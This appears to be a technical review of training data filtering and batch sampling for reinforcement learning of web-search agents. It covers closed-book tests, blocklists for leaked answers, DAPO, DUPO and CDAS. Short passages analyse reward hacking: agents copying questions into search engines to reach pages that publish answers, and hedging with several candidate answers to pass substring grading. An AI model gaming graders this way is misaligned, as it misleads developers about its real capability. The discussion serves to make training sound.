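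In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance took the questions that Zheng and colleagues had collected and filtered, and filtered them again with a different model. They sampled five answers per question from Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking), ByteDance's reasoning model, and dropped the question if any answer was correct. They then ran a search agent based on the same model eight times on each remaining question and removed those it solved every time. This left 17,000 questions for training a 32-billion-parameter model. If most of the 80,000 questions entered this second round, the two filters together removed nearly four in five. That share includes both questions Doubao answered from memory and questions its search agent always solved, so it does not show how many were removed because of memory.

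The engineers at Reflection also dropped questions that a model could answer without its search tools, reasoning that such answers probably appear often on the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not specify which model they used for this test or how many tries it got. The engineers applied two related checks to Beam's general tool-use tasks, in which the agent operates software instead of searching. The expected answer must not be guessable from the prompt alone, and a task must not pass if the agent has changed nothing.

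| Project | Model that answers without tools | Tries | Dropped if |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model to be trained | 10 | any response is correct |
| Rufus-Air | the policy, just before search training | 8 | any answer is correct |
| ByteDance's search agent (Wang and colleagues) | Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking) | 5 | any answer is correct |
| ASearcher's synthetic questions (Gao and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | several | it answers correctly |
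| Beam | not named | not given | it answers correctly |

The concern behind these tests is older than search agents. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a January 2025 report on training reasoning models, argued that questions for reinforcement learning should test correct reasoning and not reward superficial patterns or random guesses. A closed-book test applies the same principle to search, though Zheng and colleagues cite the report for its results in mathematics and coding, not as the source of their test.

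### How ASearcher makes questions harder to remember

Gao and colleagues filtered the public questions in ASearcher's training data by pass rate and a minimum number of searches. They wrote the remaining questions themselves, starting from 14,107 simple seed questions, and applied a closed-book test to the questions they produced.

A language model rewrites each seed question step by step. At each step, it either injects a fact, by adding a related detail from a source such as Wikipedia about something the question mentions, or blurs a detail that is already there. For example, one seed question asks when Michael P. Hein was born. The first rewrite replaces his name with a description of a college alumnus who was the first County Executive of Ulster County, New York. The second describes him through a decision to let the Catskill Mountain Railroad keep running between two towns. The third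 blurs the railroad into "a historic mountain railway".

The software keeps a list of the facts behind each question, and a model judges whether each new version is clear and whether its answer agrees with those facts. Gao and colleagues have QwQ-32B answer questions without tools, and they use its answers to measure difficulty and look for other valid answers. At the end, they remove the questions QwQ-32B can answer directly.

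The procedure made an average of 6.3 injections and 3.2 blurrings per seed, or 9.5 changes. Across 14,107 seeds, that is about 134,000 changes, which matches the number of generated questions Gao and colleagues report, so they seem to count every intermediate version as a question. They then selected up to three versions per seed, leaving 25,624 questions, or about 1.8 per seed. The kept versions have 6.4 changes on average, so they tend to come from about two thirds of the way through the rewrites. The fall from 134,000 to 25,624 reflects the limit of three versions as well as the closed-book test, so it does not show how many questions QwQ-32B could answer from memory.

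Rewriting makes recall less direct, because the model has to recognise Hein from the description before it can use what it knows. But the answer is the same, so a model that knows who first held the office and when Hein was born can still answer without searching. The developers therefore still need the closed-book test.

Rewriting a question can also accidentally reveal its answer. A second seed question asks where the Riggs-Hamilton American Legion Post is located. After the first rewrite, it asks for the location of an American Legion post "in Russellville, Arkansas". If the stored answer is the town, the model can copy it from the question. A closed-book test would probably remove such a question, since the model can answer it without tools.

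Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Tencent, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ASearcher's synthetic questions and obtained an agent that reliably searches ten or more times. They call this kind of training set critical because its questions need more steps than those in standard sets such as HotpotQA, which need only one or two. They do not separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of removing questions the model can answer from memory.

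### How remembered questions get through

If a model recalls the answer to a question with probability r on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it fails all n tries and the question is kept is (1 − r)^n. The table uses the numbers of tries from ByteDance, Rufus-Air and DeepResearcher.

| Chance of recall per try | Survives 5 tries | Survives 8 tries | Survives 10 tries |
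|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A question whose answer the model recalls 10% of the time has a 43% chance of passing a filter that removes any question the model answers correctly even once in eight tries without search. If it passes and the model can never find the answer by searching, perhaps because the search tool cannot reach the right page, 57% of its groups of eight rollouts in training will still contain both successes and failures. Every success will be a recalled answer. When only one rollout in a group recalls the answer, it gets the largest possible advantage.

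Developers could run more tries, which take little compute because they involve no searching. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without searching, 29 tries would bring the chance that the question survives below 5%. But a rule that drops a question after a single correct answer also removes more good questions as the number of tries grows. With 29 tries, it would drop 44% of the questions that the model gets right only 2% of the time, by luck or through a grading error. A developer could instead make 32 tries and drop only the questions answered correctly in at least 30% of them. That rule would remove 99% of the questions the model gets right half the time, but keep practically all of those it gets right 10% of the time.

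How much extra tries help depends on how consistently the model answers the same question from memory. Gao and colleagues' results for QwQ-32B without tools give some indication. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, the model was right on 23.1% of attempts and solved 31.1% of the questions at least once in four attempts. If it had had the same 23.1% chance on every question, it would have solved 65% of them at least once. Its successes were instead concentrated in fewer questions, which it got right in about three of four attempts, so even a short test would usually remove them. On xBench-DeepSearch, a set of harder search questions, it was right on 11.8% of attempts and solved 23.0% of the questions at least once. It was therefore right about half the time on the questions it could solve, and a single try would miss about half of them.

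The wording of the test also affects which questions it removes. Zheng and colleagues ask for a short answer, whereas in training the agent has to reason before each action. One question in their paper asks for the famous bridge in the birthplace of the composer of *Gloria in D Major*. A model that can write out its reasoning may get from Vivaldi to Venice to the Rialto Bridge without searching, but the same model may fail if it has to answer immediately. A short-answer test therefore probably underestimates what the policy can work out from memory during training. The ByteDance and ASearcher tests use reasoning models, which should reduce this gap.

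Strict grading can also leave in questions that the model can answer without searching. Another example in the DeepResearcher paper asks which of two filmmakers is considered a pioneer, and the stored answer is "Herschell Gordon Lewis was a pioneer". If the check requires that exact phrase, a response that gives only the filmmaker's name does not count as correct, and the question stays in the set. Even a model guessing at random would pick the right filmmaker half the time, so with an LLM judge instead of text matching, ten tries would remove such a question 99.9% of the time.

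### Which model should take the test

Testing questions on the policy itself removes only those that this policy can answer without searching. On HotpotQA, QwQ-32B answered 40% of the sampled questions without tools and Qwen2.5-7B answered 31%. Filtering with the larger model when training the smaller one therefore also removes questions that only the larger model can answer without tools, even though they are still good search questions for the smaller model.

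The main argument for a stronger model is that it catches more of the half-remembered questions. A large model may recall a fact 60% of the time when a small model recalls it 10% of the time. The small model would then miss the answer on all eight tries 43% of the time, while the large model would miss it on all five tries only 1% of the time. A stronger model also leaves some margin for what the policy will learn during training, and a developer can use the resulting set for several models without repeating the test.

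The stronger model may not know everything the policy knows, because different companies train on different text. If ByteDance's starting data had already passed the ten-try test in DeepResearcher, then a small Qwen model and Doubao had both tried its questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that Wang and colleagues then trained, had not tried them, although it belongs to the same family as the small Qwen model and probably shares much of its knowledge.

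Gao and colleagues tested the questions for ASearcher's largest agent with QwQ-32B, the same model they started training from. A later version of their paper, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, stresses that the project uses no commercial models for data or tools, which would rule out testing with a stronger proprietary model.

Filtering with a very strong model may leave too few questions. Rufus-Air's test, which used the policy itself, removed about a quarter of the candidates. Questions built from Wikipedia are especially likely to be removed, because language models are trained on Wikipedia. Reflection's pipeline for synthetic questions requires every answer to have a Wikipedia page of more than 200 words. This rule makes answers easier to verify but may also favour subjects that models already know about.

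### Why one test goes out of date

A closed-book test before training measures only what the model can answer without searching at that point. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 of reinforcement learning to 24.3% at step 300. A set of questions that all required search at the start would therefore contain a growing number that no longer require it.

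The rise has several possible causes. Training may improve the model's reasoning, so it can combine facts it already had, or teach it to give answers in the expected form. It may also add knowledge, since the final answers are part of the text that each update reinforces. Repeated exposure to the same question is probably not the main cause, because Tang and colleagues' main runs go through the training questions only once.

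Their method, SAAS, tests every question again during training. For each question, the current policy makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search enabled, and the software assigns one of three labels:

- The question does not need search if at least two of the four attempts without search are correct.
- It needs search if none of those four is correct but at least one attempt with search is.
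- In all other cases the label is undetermined.

SAAS keeps every question and uses the labels to adjust the reward. If a question does not need search, a correct rollout loses 0.05 for each search it made. If the question needs search, a correct rollout loses 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that any correct rollout used. SAAS applies these penalties only in a second stage of training, once accuracy has stopped improving, because agents penalized from the start may avoid searching before they have learned to do it well.

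With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS reached an average accuracy of 45.8% on seven test sets. Accuracy fell to 42.8% when Tang and colleagues labelled the questions only once, using the model as it was before training. This supports re-testing, but the comparison covers one small model and the difference is three points. Training with no search penalty was slightly more accurate, at 46.5%, but used twice as many searches (2.26 per question instead of 1.13). Up-to-date labels therefore let the agent search less without losing much accuracy.

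The threshold of two correct answers for labelling a question as not needing search also mattered. Accuracy was 43.1% with a threshold of one, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four. In SAAS, with a threshold of one, a lucky guess makes the software penalise searches that the agent needed. In a filter, the same guess removes only one question, so a threshold of one does less harm there.

Re-testing leaves each question with four search rollouts for training instead of eight. With a right-or-wrong reward, a question with a true pass rate of 10% would then produce both right and wrong answers 34% of the time instead of 57%. The effect is smaller in SAAS because it gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer.

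The no-search rollouts may also speed up the change they measure, by helping the model learn to answer more questions without searching. Tang and colleagues compute advantages separately for rollouts with and without search, which implies that both kinds update the model, so the policy practices answering from memory. A developer who only wants to know which questions have become answerable without search could leave the no-search rollouts out of the update, or run a separate closed-book test about every hundred steps and remove the questions the model answers correctly.

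### Pages that publish the question with its answer

A closed-book test cannot detect leaked answers that exist only on the web. Many training questions come from public datasets, and copies of those datasets appear on hosting sites, in research papers and on blogs. An agent that pastes the whole question into a search engine may find a page with both the question and its answer. The question passes the test because the model did not know the answer beforehand, but the agent can solve it with one search.

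Some questions can be answered by copying them into a search engine. A pass-rate band removes such a question only if the agent finds the page with the answer nearly every time. If the page appears only when the agent's query closely follows the wording of the question, some rollouts succeed and others fail. The rollouts that copied the question then have positive advantages, and the update trains the agent to copy questions more often.

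Reflection's engineers took many of Beam's search tasks from public collections, which exposed the tasks to this problem. According to the Beam report, they check for answers that appear in the question itself by comparing the question's text with the answer and asking an LLM judge. For answers on the web, they examined the URLs the model had searched and built two layers of blocklists. The first blocks URL patterns that belong to known collections of answers, such as datasets, papers and blogs. The second blocks any page whose content approximately matches both the question and its answer.

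The second layer requires both matches because a genuine source also contains the answer. The agent should find a biography that gives Hein's date of birth, but a page with the date next to the full question is probably a copy of the dataset. The match is approximate because copies can differ in punctuation, layout or a few words.

The blocklists probably miss some leaks. A page that paraphrases or translates the question, or that answers the simpler question from which a blurred one was made, might not match closely enough to be blocked. Leaks can also reach the agent before it opens a page, because Beam's search tool returns about 200 characters of preview text with each result. The blocking therefore has to cover search results as well as page visits.

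A developer who trains against a fixed snapshot of the web, as Coelho and colleagues do, could scan the whole snapshot once for copied questions, but new copies keep appearing on the live web. Gao and colleagues have published ASearcher's training data, which lets other researchers reuse it but also creates new pages that pair its questions with their answers. Later models may memorize the answers from those pages during pretraining, so each new model needs its own closed-book test.

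## Dropping questions during training and refilling the batch

Screening before training does not catch every question that will waste rollouts. Some groups of eight rollouts will still receive identical rewards during training, and the software has to handle them.

Suppose a batch contains 64 questions with 8 rollouts each. In 30 of these groups, all the rollouts receive the same reward, and in the other 34 the rewards are mixed. DAPO draws new questions until it has 64 mixed groups. ASearcher, the agent of Gao and colleagues, drops the uniform groups and trains on whichever others have finished. DUPO, the method used to train WebSailor, fills the 30 empty places with copies of mixed groups.

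### What dropping a group changes

When every rollout in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group does not change the direction of the reward-based update. Dropping the group affects the size of the update, the compute it requires, and any part of the training objective that does not depend on rewards.

The gradient's size changes because the software averages over questions. If the 30 uniform groups stay in the batch, each mixed group counts for 1/64 of the average. If the software drops them and averages over the rest, each mixed group counts for 1/34, which is 1.88 times as much. This difference has less effect in DAPO because it uses AdamW, a standard update rule that divides each step by a running estimate of how large recent gradients have been. If about half the groups were uniform in every batch, AdamW would cancel nearly all of the shrinkage from keeping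 them. It cannot cancel changes from one step to the next, so a batch with few mixed groups still produces a smaller step than the batches around it.

AdamW also cannot remove the noise that comes from having few informative questions. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of items in it, so an update from 64 mixed groups is about 27% less noisy than one from 34. Dropping uniform groups still leaves only 34 mixed groups, and getting more requires new rollouts.

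Dropping uniform groups saves computation because the update would otherwise pass their rollouts through the model again, even though they have zero advantage. In the example, this saves 47% of the update's computation if the dropped rollouts are of average length. Web agents gain less than models with short rollouts because they spend most of their training time searching and reading.

Some versions of the objective also contain terms that act on uniform groups, such as the KL penalty. In a uniform group, this penalty is the only term that updates the model, and it pulls the model back towards its earlier copy even when all eight rollouts were correct. Dropping the group removes the penalty for that question. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The objectives for WebSailor and ASearcher also omit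 it, so dropping uniform groups does not remove a KL penalty for these agents.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its choice of words, would also act on uniform groups. It might even help on questions that the model always fails, since it encourages the model to try something different. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) decided that their agent in *WebSailor-V2*, the successor to WebSailor, did not need one because its choices stayed varied throughout training, unlike those of models trained on mathematics. They suggest that the changing results of web searches keep the agent from settling into a fixed routine.

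### Drawing new questions until the batch is full

For each model update in DAPO's dynamic sampling, the software draws a batch of questions, runs a group of rollouts on each with the current model, and grades them. It discards groups whose rollouts all received the same grade and puts the rest in a buffer. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the planned batch, it draws another batch of questions without updating the model. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the model.

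In the example, the first round yields 34 mixed groups and a second round of 64 questions yields about 34 more, which is enough to fill the batch. By then the software has run 1,024 rollouts, 480 of them in groups it threw away. If it could stop at exactly 64 mixed groups, it would need to run about 120 groups on average.

Refilling the batch takes as many rollouts per mixed group as dropping the uniform groups and training on what is left. One DAPO update from 68 groups uses as many rollouts as two smaller updates from 34 groups each. Refilling gives every update a full set of informative questions, but the second half of the rollouts come from a model that has not yet learned from the first half.

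*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training down. When the software waits for a whole batch, the longest rollouts determine the waiting time, so running more rollouts alongside them adds little. This is true only if the software starts enough extra rollouts at the beginning. Otherwise it has to wait for a second round. Limits on search requests make it harder for a web agent to start many extra rollouts at once.

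The best evidence for dynamic sampling comes from mathematics. ByteDance researchers added DAPO's techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured its score on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four changes to long-answer handling, update clipping and loss averaging raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems, even though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each. They added dynamic sampling last, so the result shows its effect only in combination with the other four changes. The run with dynamic sampling also used more rollouts per update.

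#### WebDancer

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, applied DAPO to a web agent at Alibaba. They first had two strong models attempt synthetic questions and trained the agent to imitate the best of the correct attempts. They then ran reinforcement learning on the questions that had supplied no examples for imitation training. The strong models had failed some of these questions, so the pool probably had a higher share of hard and faulty questions than the original set.

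Wu and colleagues therefore wanted dynamic sampling mainly to ignore invalid questions. If a stored answer is wrong, all eight rollouts should fail and the software drops the group. This protection is incomplete because DAPO drops only the group and leaves the question in the pool. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of answers, about 15% of groups on such a question are mixed and therefore kept, the same share that gets through screening. If the question is drawn five times during training, there is a 55% chance that at least one group is kept and its update rewards an incorrect answer. Ambiguous questions get through far more easily than questions with wrong stored answers.

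The final agent, based on QwQ-32B, scored 51.5% on GAIA, against 37.8% for the same model with the same tools and no training. This gain comes from the synthetic questions, the imitation stage and reinforcement learning together. Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made answers more consistent but otherwise improved agents built on reasoning models such as QwQ only marginally. They suggest that very long rollouts make the reward too sparse. Dynamic sampling ensures that each group contains a success and a failure, but it cannot solve this problem because the model still receives only one reward for a rollout with dozens of decisions.

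Wu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, and the agent solved only 5% of the GAIA questions in three attempts. Refilling the batch also takes much more computation when the model rarely succeeds. At a true pass rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups are mixed, so the software must run about 13 groups for each one it keeps. Dynamic sampling therefore works best with a model that can already solve a fair share of its questions.

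#### DSPO, the clearest test on a search agent

In *DSPO*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of filter on a search agent and removed it in a separate run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a simple keyword search tool. Their software draws a question, runs a group of rollouts and keeps the group only if it is mixed, repeating until the batch is full.

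Their method also changes how the update limits itself. Most versions of GRPO compute a ratio for every token, which compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. DSPO uses one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Gu and colleagues ran versions with and without each change, and these are the average scores on seven question sets:

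| How the ratio is computed | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| For each token | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| For the whole rollout | 0.313 | 0.531 |

The filter added 0.218 when the software used one ratio for the whole rollout and only 0.029 when it used a ratio for each token. Both runs with token ratios collapsed early in training, with rewards rising briefly and then falling sharply, so they provide little evidence about the filter. The case for the filter depends on the second row, where the run without it was stable but stopped improving at a low score.

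The size of this gain may not carry over to other web agents. Many questions in these two datasets are easy, and a developer who has already screened questions by pass rate should have fewer uniform groups left to remove. Each update in the filtered run also drew on more rollouts, so some of the gain may come from the extra sampling.

The scoring rule is also a concern, because in both training and testing Gu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the text of the reference answer. An answer that lists several candidates is therefore more likely to pass. In one of their examples, the question asks for a man's occupation and the agent lists journalist, attorney, soldier and politician. If the filter helped the agent learn to hedge like this, test scores would rise along with the reward. The rise in test scores that Gu and colleagues present as evidence against reward hacking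 therefore cannot rule out this form of it.

### Training on whatever has finished

Gao and colleagues also drop uniform groups when training ASearcher, but their software updates the model as soon as enough rollouts have finished to form a batch. The remaining rollouts continue and join a later batch.

In such a system, a uniform group causes only a small delay because the software discards it and uses the next finished group instead. Filling a batch of 64 still takes about 120 groups if 53% are mixed, so Gao and colleagues save no rollouts compared with DAPO, but they avoid leaving processors idle at the end of each round.

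The drawback is that some of the data is slightly out of date. A long rollout can span several updates, so an earlier version of the model may have written its first searches and a later version its answer. The objective partly corrects for this by comparing the current model's probabilities with the older ones. Questions also reach the model in a different order. The software can compute advantages only when a whole group has finished, so groups with short rollouts tend to enter training before longer ones that started earlier. This is less harmful than cutting off long rollouts, because they still enter training eventually.

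Gao and colleagues drop a group if all its rewards are identical, so the filter's effect depends on how answers are scored. For the 32-billion-parameter agent, an LLM judge marks each answer right or wrong. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter agents, the reward is a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, multiplied by a formatting score. Eight wrong answers can get different rewards because they share different numbers of words with the reference, and the group then stays in. The filter therefore removes fewer groups from the smaller agents' training, and some of the groups it keeps contain no correct answer.

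Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their largest agent's average scores by 9.1 points on GAIA, 13.4 on xBench-DeepSearch and 12.0 on Frames, a third set of research questions. They compared the agent before and after training, so the filter's share of these gains is unknown.

### Copying the mixed groups

For Li and colleagues, who built the first WebSailor, DAPO's refilling was too slow because it can force the software to run rollouts for one batch in several rounds. DUPO runs one round and makes up the shortfall from what it already has:

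1. Before training, the developers remove only the questions that the model solves in all eight attempts.
2. In each training step, the software draws 128 questions and runs eight rollouts on each.
3. A judge grades the answers, and the software computes the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.
4. The software removes every group whose standard deviation is zero.
5. It fills each empty place with a copy of a mixed group from the same batch, chosen at random.
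6. It updates the model on the refilled batch of 128.

A group with one correct rollout out of eight is as likely to be copied as a group with four or seven, so DUPO does not favor the hardest questions. The "duplicating" in its name refers only to how it fills the empty places in the batch. It repeats the same eight rollouts with the same advantages and runs no new rollouts on the copied question.

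The description of the fourth step does not settle what happens to a group with eight wrong answers, one of which also breaks the format. The standard deviation is above zero, so the software would keep the group and might copy it, although the published objective excludes it.

#### The objective

DUPO's objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

average over mixed groups of [ (1 / T) × sum over tokens of min( r × A, clip(r) × A ) ]

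T is the number of tokens the model wrote in the group's eight rollouts, not counting search results and page summaries. A is the advantage of the token's rollout. The ratio r is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Clip(r) keeps this ratio between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, and taking the smaller of the two products removes the gain from changing the model too much in one step. DAPO sets ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28. If a token in a successful rollout started with a probability of 10%, it stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 12.8%.

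The average covers only mixed groups, in which at least one of the G rollouts is correct and at least one is incorrect. This is essentially DAPO's objective, applied to the text that the agent wrote, and DUPO's copying of groups does not appear in it. Both methods estimate this average, but DAPO collects more groups, while DUPO counts some of its groups more than once.

#### What the copies are worth

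In the example, the software fills 30 places with copies of the 34 mixed groups. Those groups then fill all 64 places, so their average weight is 64/34 = 1.88. Every mixed group would have this same weight if the software dropped the uniform groups and averaged over the other 34, so copying only makes the weights less even. If the software chooses each copy independently, about 14 groups appear once, 13 appear twice and 7 appear three times or more.

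Uneven weights make the average noisier. A standard formula from survey statistics converts them into an equivalent number of equally weighted groups:

effective number of groups = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 64 and their squares add up to about 150 on average, so the effective number of independent groups is 64² / 150, or about 27. If the software had dropped the uniform groups instead, the effective number would be 34 and the update would be less noisy. The noise is about 11% higher with the weights. This calculation treats all mixed groups as equally informative, which is a simplification.

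The loss grows as mixed groups become scarcer, and so does the cost of refilling with new questions:

| Mixed groups out of 64 | Average weight after copying | Effective number of groups | Groups DAPO would sample to get 64 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.28 | 43 | 82 |
| 34 | 1.88 | 27 | 120 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 14 | 256 |

The software could avoid most of the loss by copying no group more than once. In the main example, 30 groups would then have a weight of 2 and four would have a weight of 1, so the effective number would be 33.

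Copying also saves no computation, because the software still has to process 64 groups for the update, although only 34 are different. Li and colleagues mention padding as the alternative, which suggests that they needed a batch of fixed size. A full batch also keeps the number of updates constant. WebSailor's training uses a batch size of 128 and a mini-batch size of 32, so the software makes several smaller updates in each step. It would make fewer if the uniform groups were dropped and not replaced with copies.

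The effect of copying a group depends on whether both copies fall in the same mini-batch. If they do, the group counts double. The limits on r do not prevent this, because they apply to each token's probability and not to the group's weight. If the copies fall in different mini-batches, the model has already been updated on the first copy before it trains on the second. Some tokens will then have reached their limit and add nothing to the update, so the second copy has a weaker effect than the first.

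Copying a mixed group also copies any flaw in it. Li and colleagues checked their synthetic questions by hand and found that some have more than one valid answer, although the stored answer always fits the conditions. Such questions tend to give mixed groups, and the update then discourages valid answers that do not match the stored one. In the example, a copied group has at least twice the weight of an uncopied one.

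#### The reported speedup

Li and colleagues report that DUPO is about two to three times as fast as DAPO's dynamic sampling. They state this in one sentence of the method description and give no table of timings. The figure is plausible. DUPO always needs one round of rollouts. If rollouts take up most of the time and the software draws whole batches, DAPO needs two rounds when at least half of the groups are mixed and three when between a third and a half are.

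A faster step does not necessarily mean faster learning. In the example, DAPO takes twice as long per step as DUPO but trains on 64 to 68 different mixed groups, while DUPO's update carries about as much information as 27. DAPO therefore gets about 2.4 times as much information in twice the time, so the time saved by copying gives no advantage. DUPO does update the model twice as often, and the second update can use rollouts from an improved model. Dropping the uniform groups without copying others would have the same benefit and use slightly more information per step.

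#### What WebSailor's results show

Li and colleagues trained WebSailor by reinforcement learning for only 50 steps, or 6,400 groups and about 51,000 rollouts. The agent's accuracy rose during this training on all four of their benchmarks, most of all on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. Accuracy on a single attempt improved proportionally much more than the chance of solving a question at least once in three attempts, so training mostly made the agent more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, reached 12.0% on the English questions and 30.1% on the Chinese ones.

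These gains come from reinforcement learning as a whole. Li and colleagues separately tested the imitation stage that came before it and found that an agent without that stage ended up much weaker. They did not test refilling the batch with new questions or dropping uniform groups without copying, so their results don't show whether copying helped, made no difference or did slight harm. They also write that training remained slow even with DUPO.

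### Later agents without copying

Alibaba's WebSailor-V2 no longer uses copying to refill the batch. Li and colleagues write that they skip dynamic sampling for efficiency and rely on larger batches and groups to reduce noise. Their new objective no longer requires groups to be mixed, so uniform groups stay in the batch with advantages of zero. Larger groups are also less often uniform. They list a batch size of 128, the same as in the first version, so the increase may be mostly in group size, which they do not list.

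Reinforcement learning still improved this agent a great deal:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, English | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 28.3 | 44.1 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GAIA | 66.0 | 74.1 |

A web agent can therefore make large gains without copying or refilling. The comparison cannot show whether copying would have increased these gains, because the second version also had a different starting model, new questions, more tools and four times as much room for text in each rollout.

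WebSailor-V2 drops some individual rollouts instead. Li and colleagues found that training on every failed rollout made the agent unstable and could eventually ruin the format of its output, so they leave some failures out of the update, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer. If two of a group's eight rollouts succeed and two of the six failures are left out, the group loses a third of its negative weight and none of its positive weight, so the update encourages the successes more than it discourages the failures.

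The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the same laboratory, describes a similar algorithm, but its listed changes to GRPO include neither the removal of uniform groups from a batch nor copying. Before training starts, the Tongyi team removes questions that the model always or never solves. As the model improves, a separate process refreshes the pool without interrupting training, which avoids the delay that DUPO was designed to reduce. Rollouts also run asynchronously, as in ASearcher.

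Both teams conclude that the quality of the questions and the stability of the search tools matter more than the choice of algorithm. Li and colleagues base this on trials of many algorithms and techniques, but they don't report separate results for each. If this conclusion is right, the difference between copying, dropping and refilling may be small compared with the effect of better questions.

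### Predicting which questions will be useful

Dropping, refilling and copying all start after the software has generated the wasted rollouts. Kong, Guo and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, try to avoid drawing the questions that lead to them. Their method, Competence-Difficulty Alignment Sampling (CDAS), keeps a running estimate of how difficult each problem is for the model. They tested it on mathematics and programming, without web search.

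Each time the model attempts a problem, the software compares the model's pass rate with the rate it expected. The expected rate rises with the model's estimated competence and falls with the problem's estimated difficulty. If the expected rate was 50% and the model solves the problem in two of eight rollouts, the problem was 0.25 harder than expected. The problem's estimated difficulty is the average of these differences over all its appearances in training, and the model's estimated competence is the negative of the average estimated difficulty of all problems. For each batch, the software picks the problems whose estimated difficulty is closest to the model's estimated competence, half from just above it and half from just below.

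The long-run average helps because the pass rate in a single group of rollouts can be misleading. Kong and colleagues picked two problems that the model had solved in all eight rollouts the last time it saw them. In 32 further attempts, it solved one every time and the other 69% of the time. At a true pass rate of 69%, the model would succeed in all eight rollouts about 5% of the time. Dynamic sampling would drop that group, but this does little harm because the problem can come up again.

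Kong and colleagues compared CDAS with drawing problems at random and with DAPO's dynamic sampling. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Task and model | Random | Dynamic sampling | CDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.09 | 45.52 | 45.89 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B | 46.28 | 46.62 | 47.22 |
| Mathematics, OctoThinker-8B | 35.30 | 36.47 | 36.52 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15.24 | 18.32 | 18.24 |

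CDAS and dynamic sampling differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which is too little to rank them, and both did better than random sampling in every row. But on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took 57% less time with CDAS than with dynamic sampling, a 2.33-fold speedup. This is close to DUPO's reported speedup for web agents, and it suggests that dynamic sampling often had to draw more than two batches of questions to fill one.

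In the same experiment, dynamic sampling reached an average accuracy of 43.99% after 55 steps, about the same as random sampling after 110 steps (44.09%). Each of its steps took more than twice as long, since random sampling takes about as long as CDAS, so the two methods needed roughly the same total time to reach that accuracy. This fits the arithmetic of the example, in which refilling gives each update more information but does not get more information from each rollout. Kong and colleagues' objective also includes a KL penalty, so dynamic sampling may have had a second effect in their experiment by removing the penalty's pull on uniform groups.

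CDAS would be harder to use for web agents because each problem has to appear in many batches. Kong and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems with 1,024 in each batch, so their 110 steps covered the whole set about 15 times. They drew problems at random for the first pass to get an initial estimate for each one, which took about seven steps. ASearcher's training sets contain about 35,000 questions, so a first pass with 128 in each batch would take more than 270 steps. WebSailor's entire run covered at most 6,400 questions, counting repeats. A web agent's developers could instead start from the pass rates they already measured when screening the questions. Those rates come from the model before training, so they would become less accurate as the model improved.

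## How filtering and reward scaling together set the weight of each success

The choice of questions affects how many groups contain both successes and failures. It also affects how strongly each success changes the model, because GRPO divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a filter keeps only rarely solved questions, each success carries more weight, even if it came from a lucky guess or a grading mistake.

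### Why a rare success weighs more

Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and each success scores Δ more than each failure. The group's mean is kΔ/G above the failures' score, so a success lies Δ(G − k)/G above the mean. The sample standard deviation of the rewards is Δ × √(k(G − k) / (G(G − 1))). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives:

advantage of a success = √( (G − k)(G − 1) / (kG) )

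Chang and colleagues use this formula to explain a choice they made when training Rufus-Air's search agent. The formula multiplies the earlier square-root formula by a factor slightly below 1 that comes from the sample standard deviation. The table shows its values for groups of 16, the size they used. The last column shows the value a success would get if the software subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

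| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Success without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.56 | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.02 | −0.47 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 0.06 |

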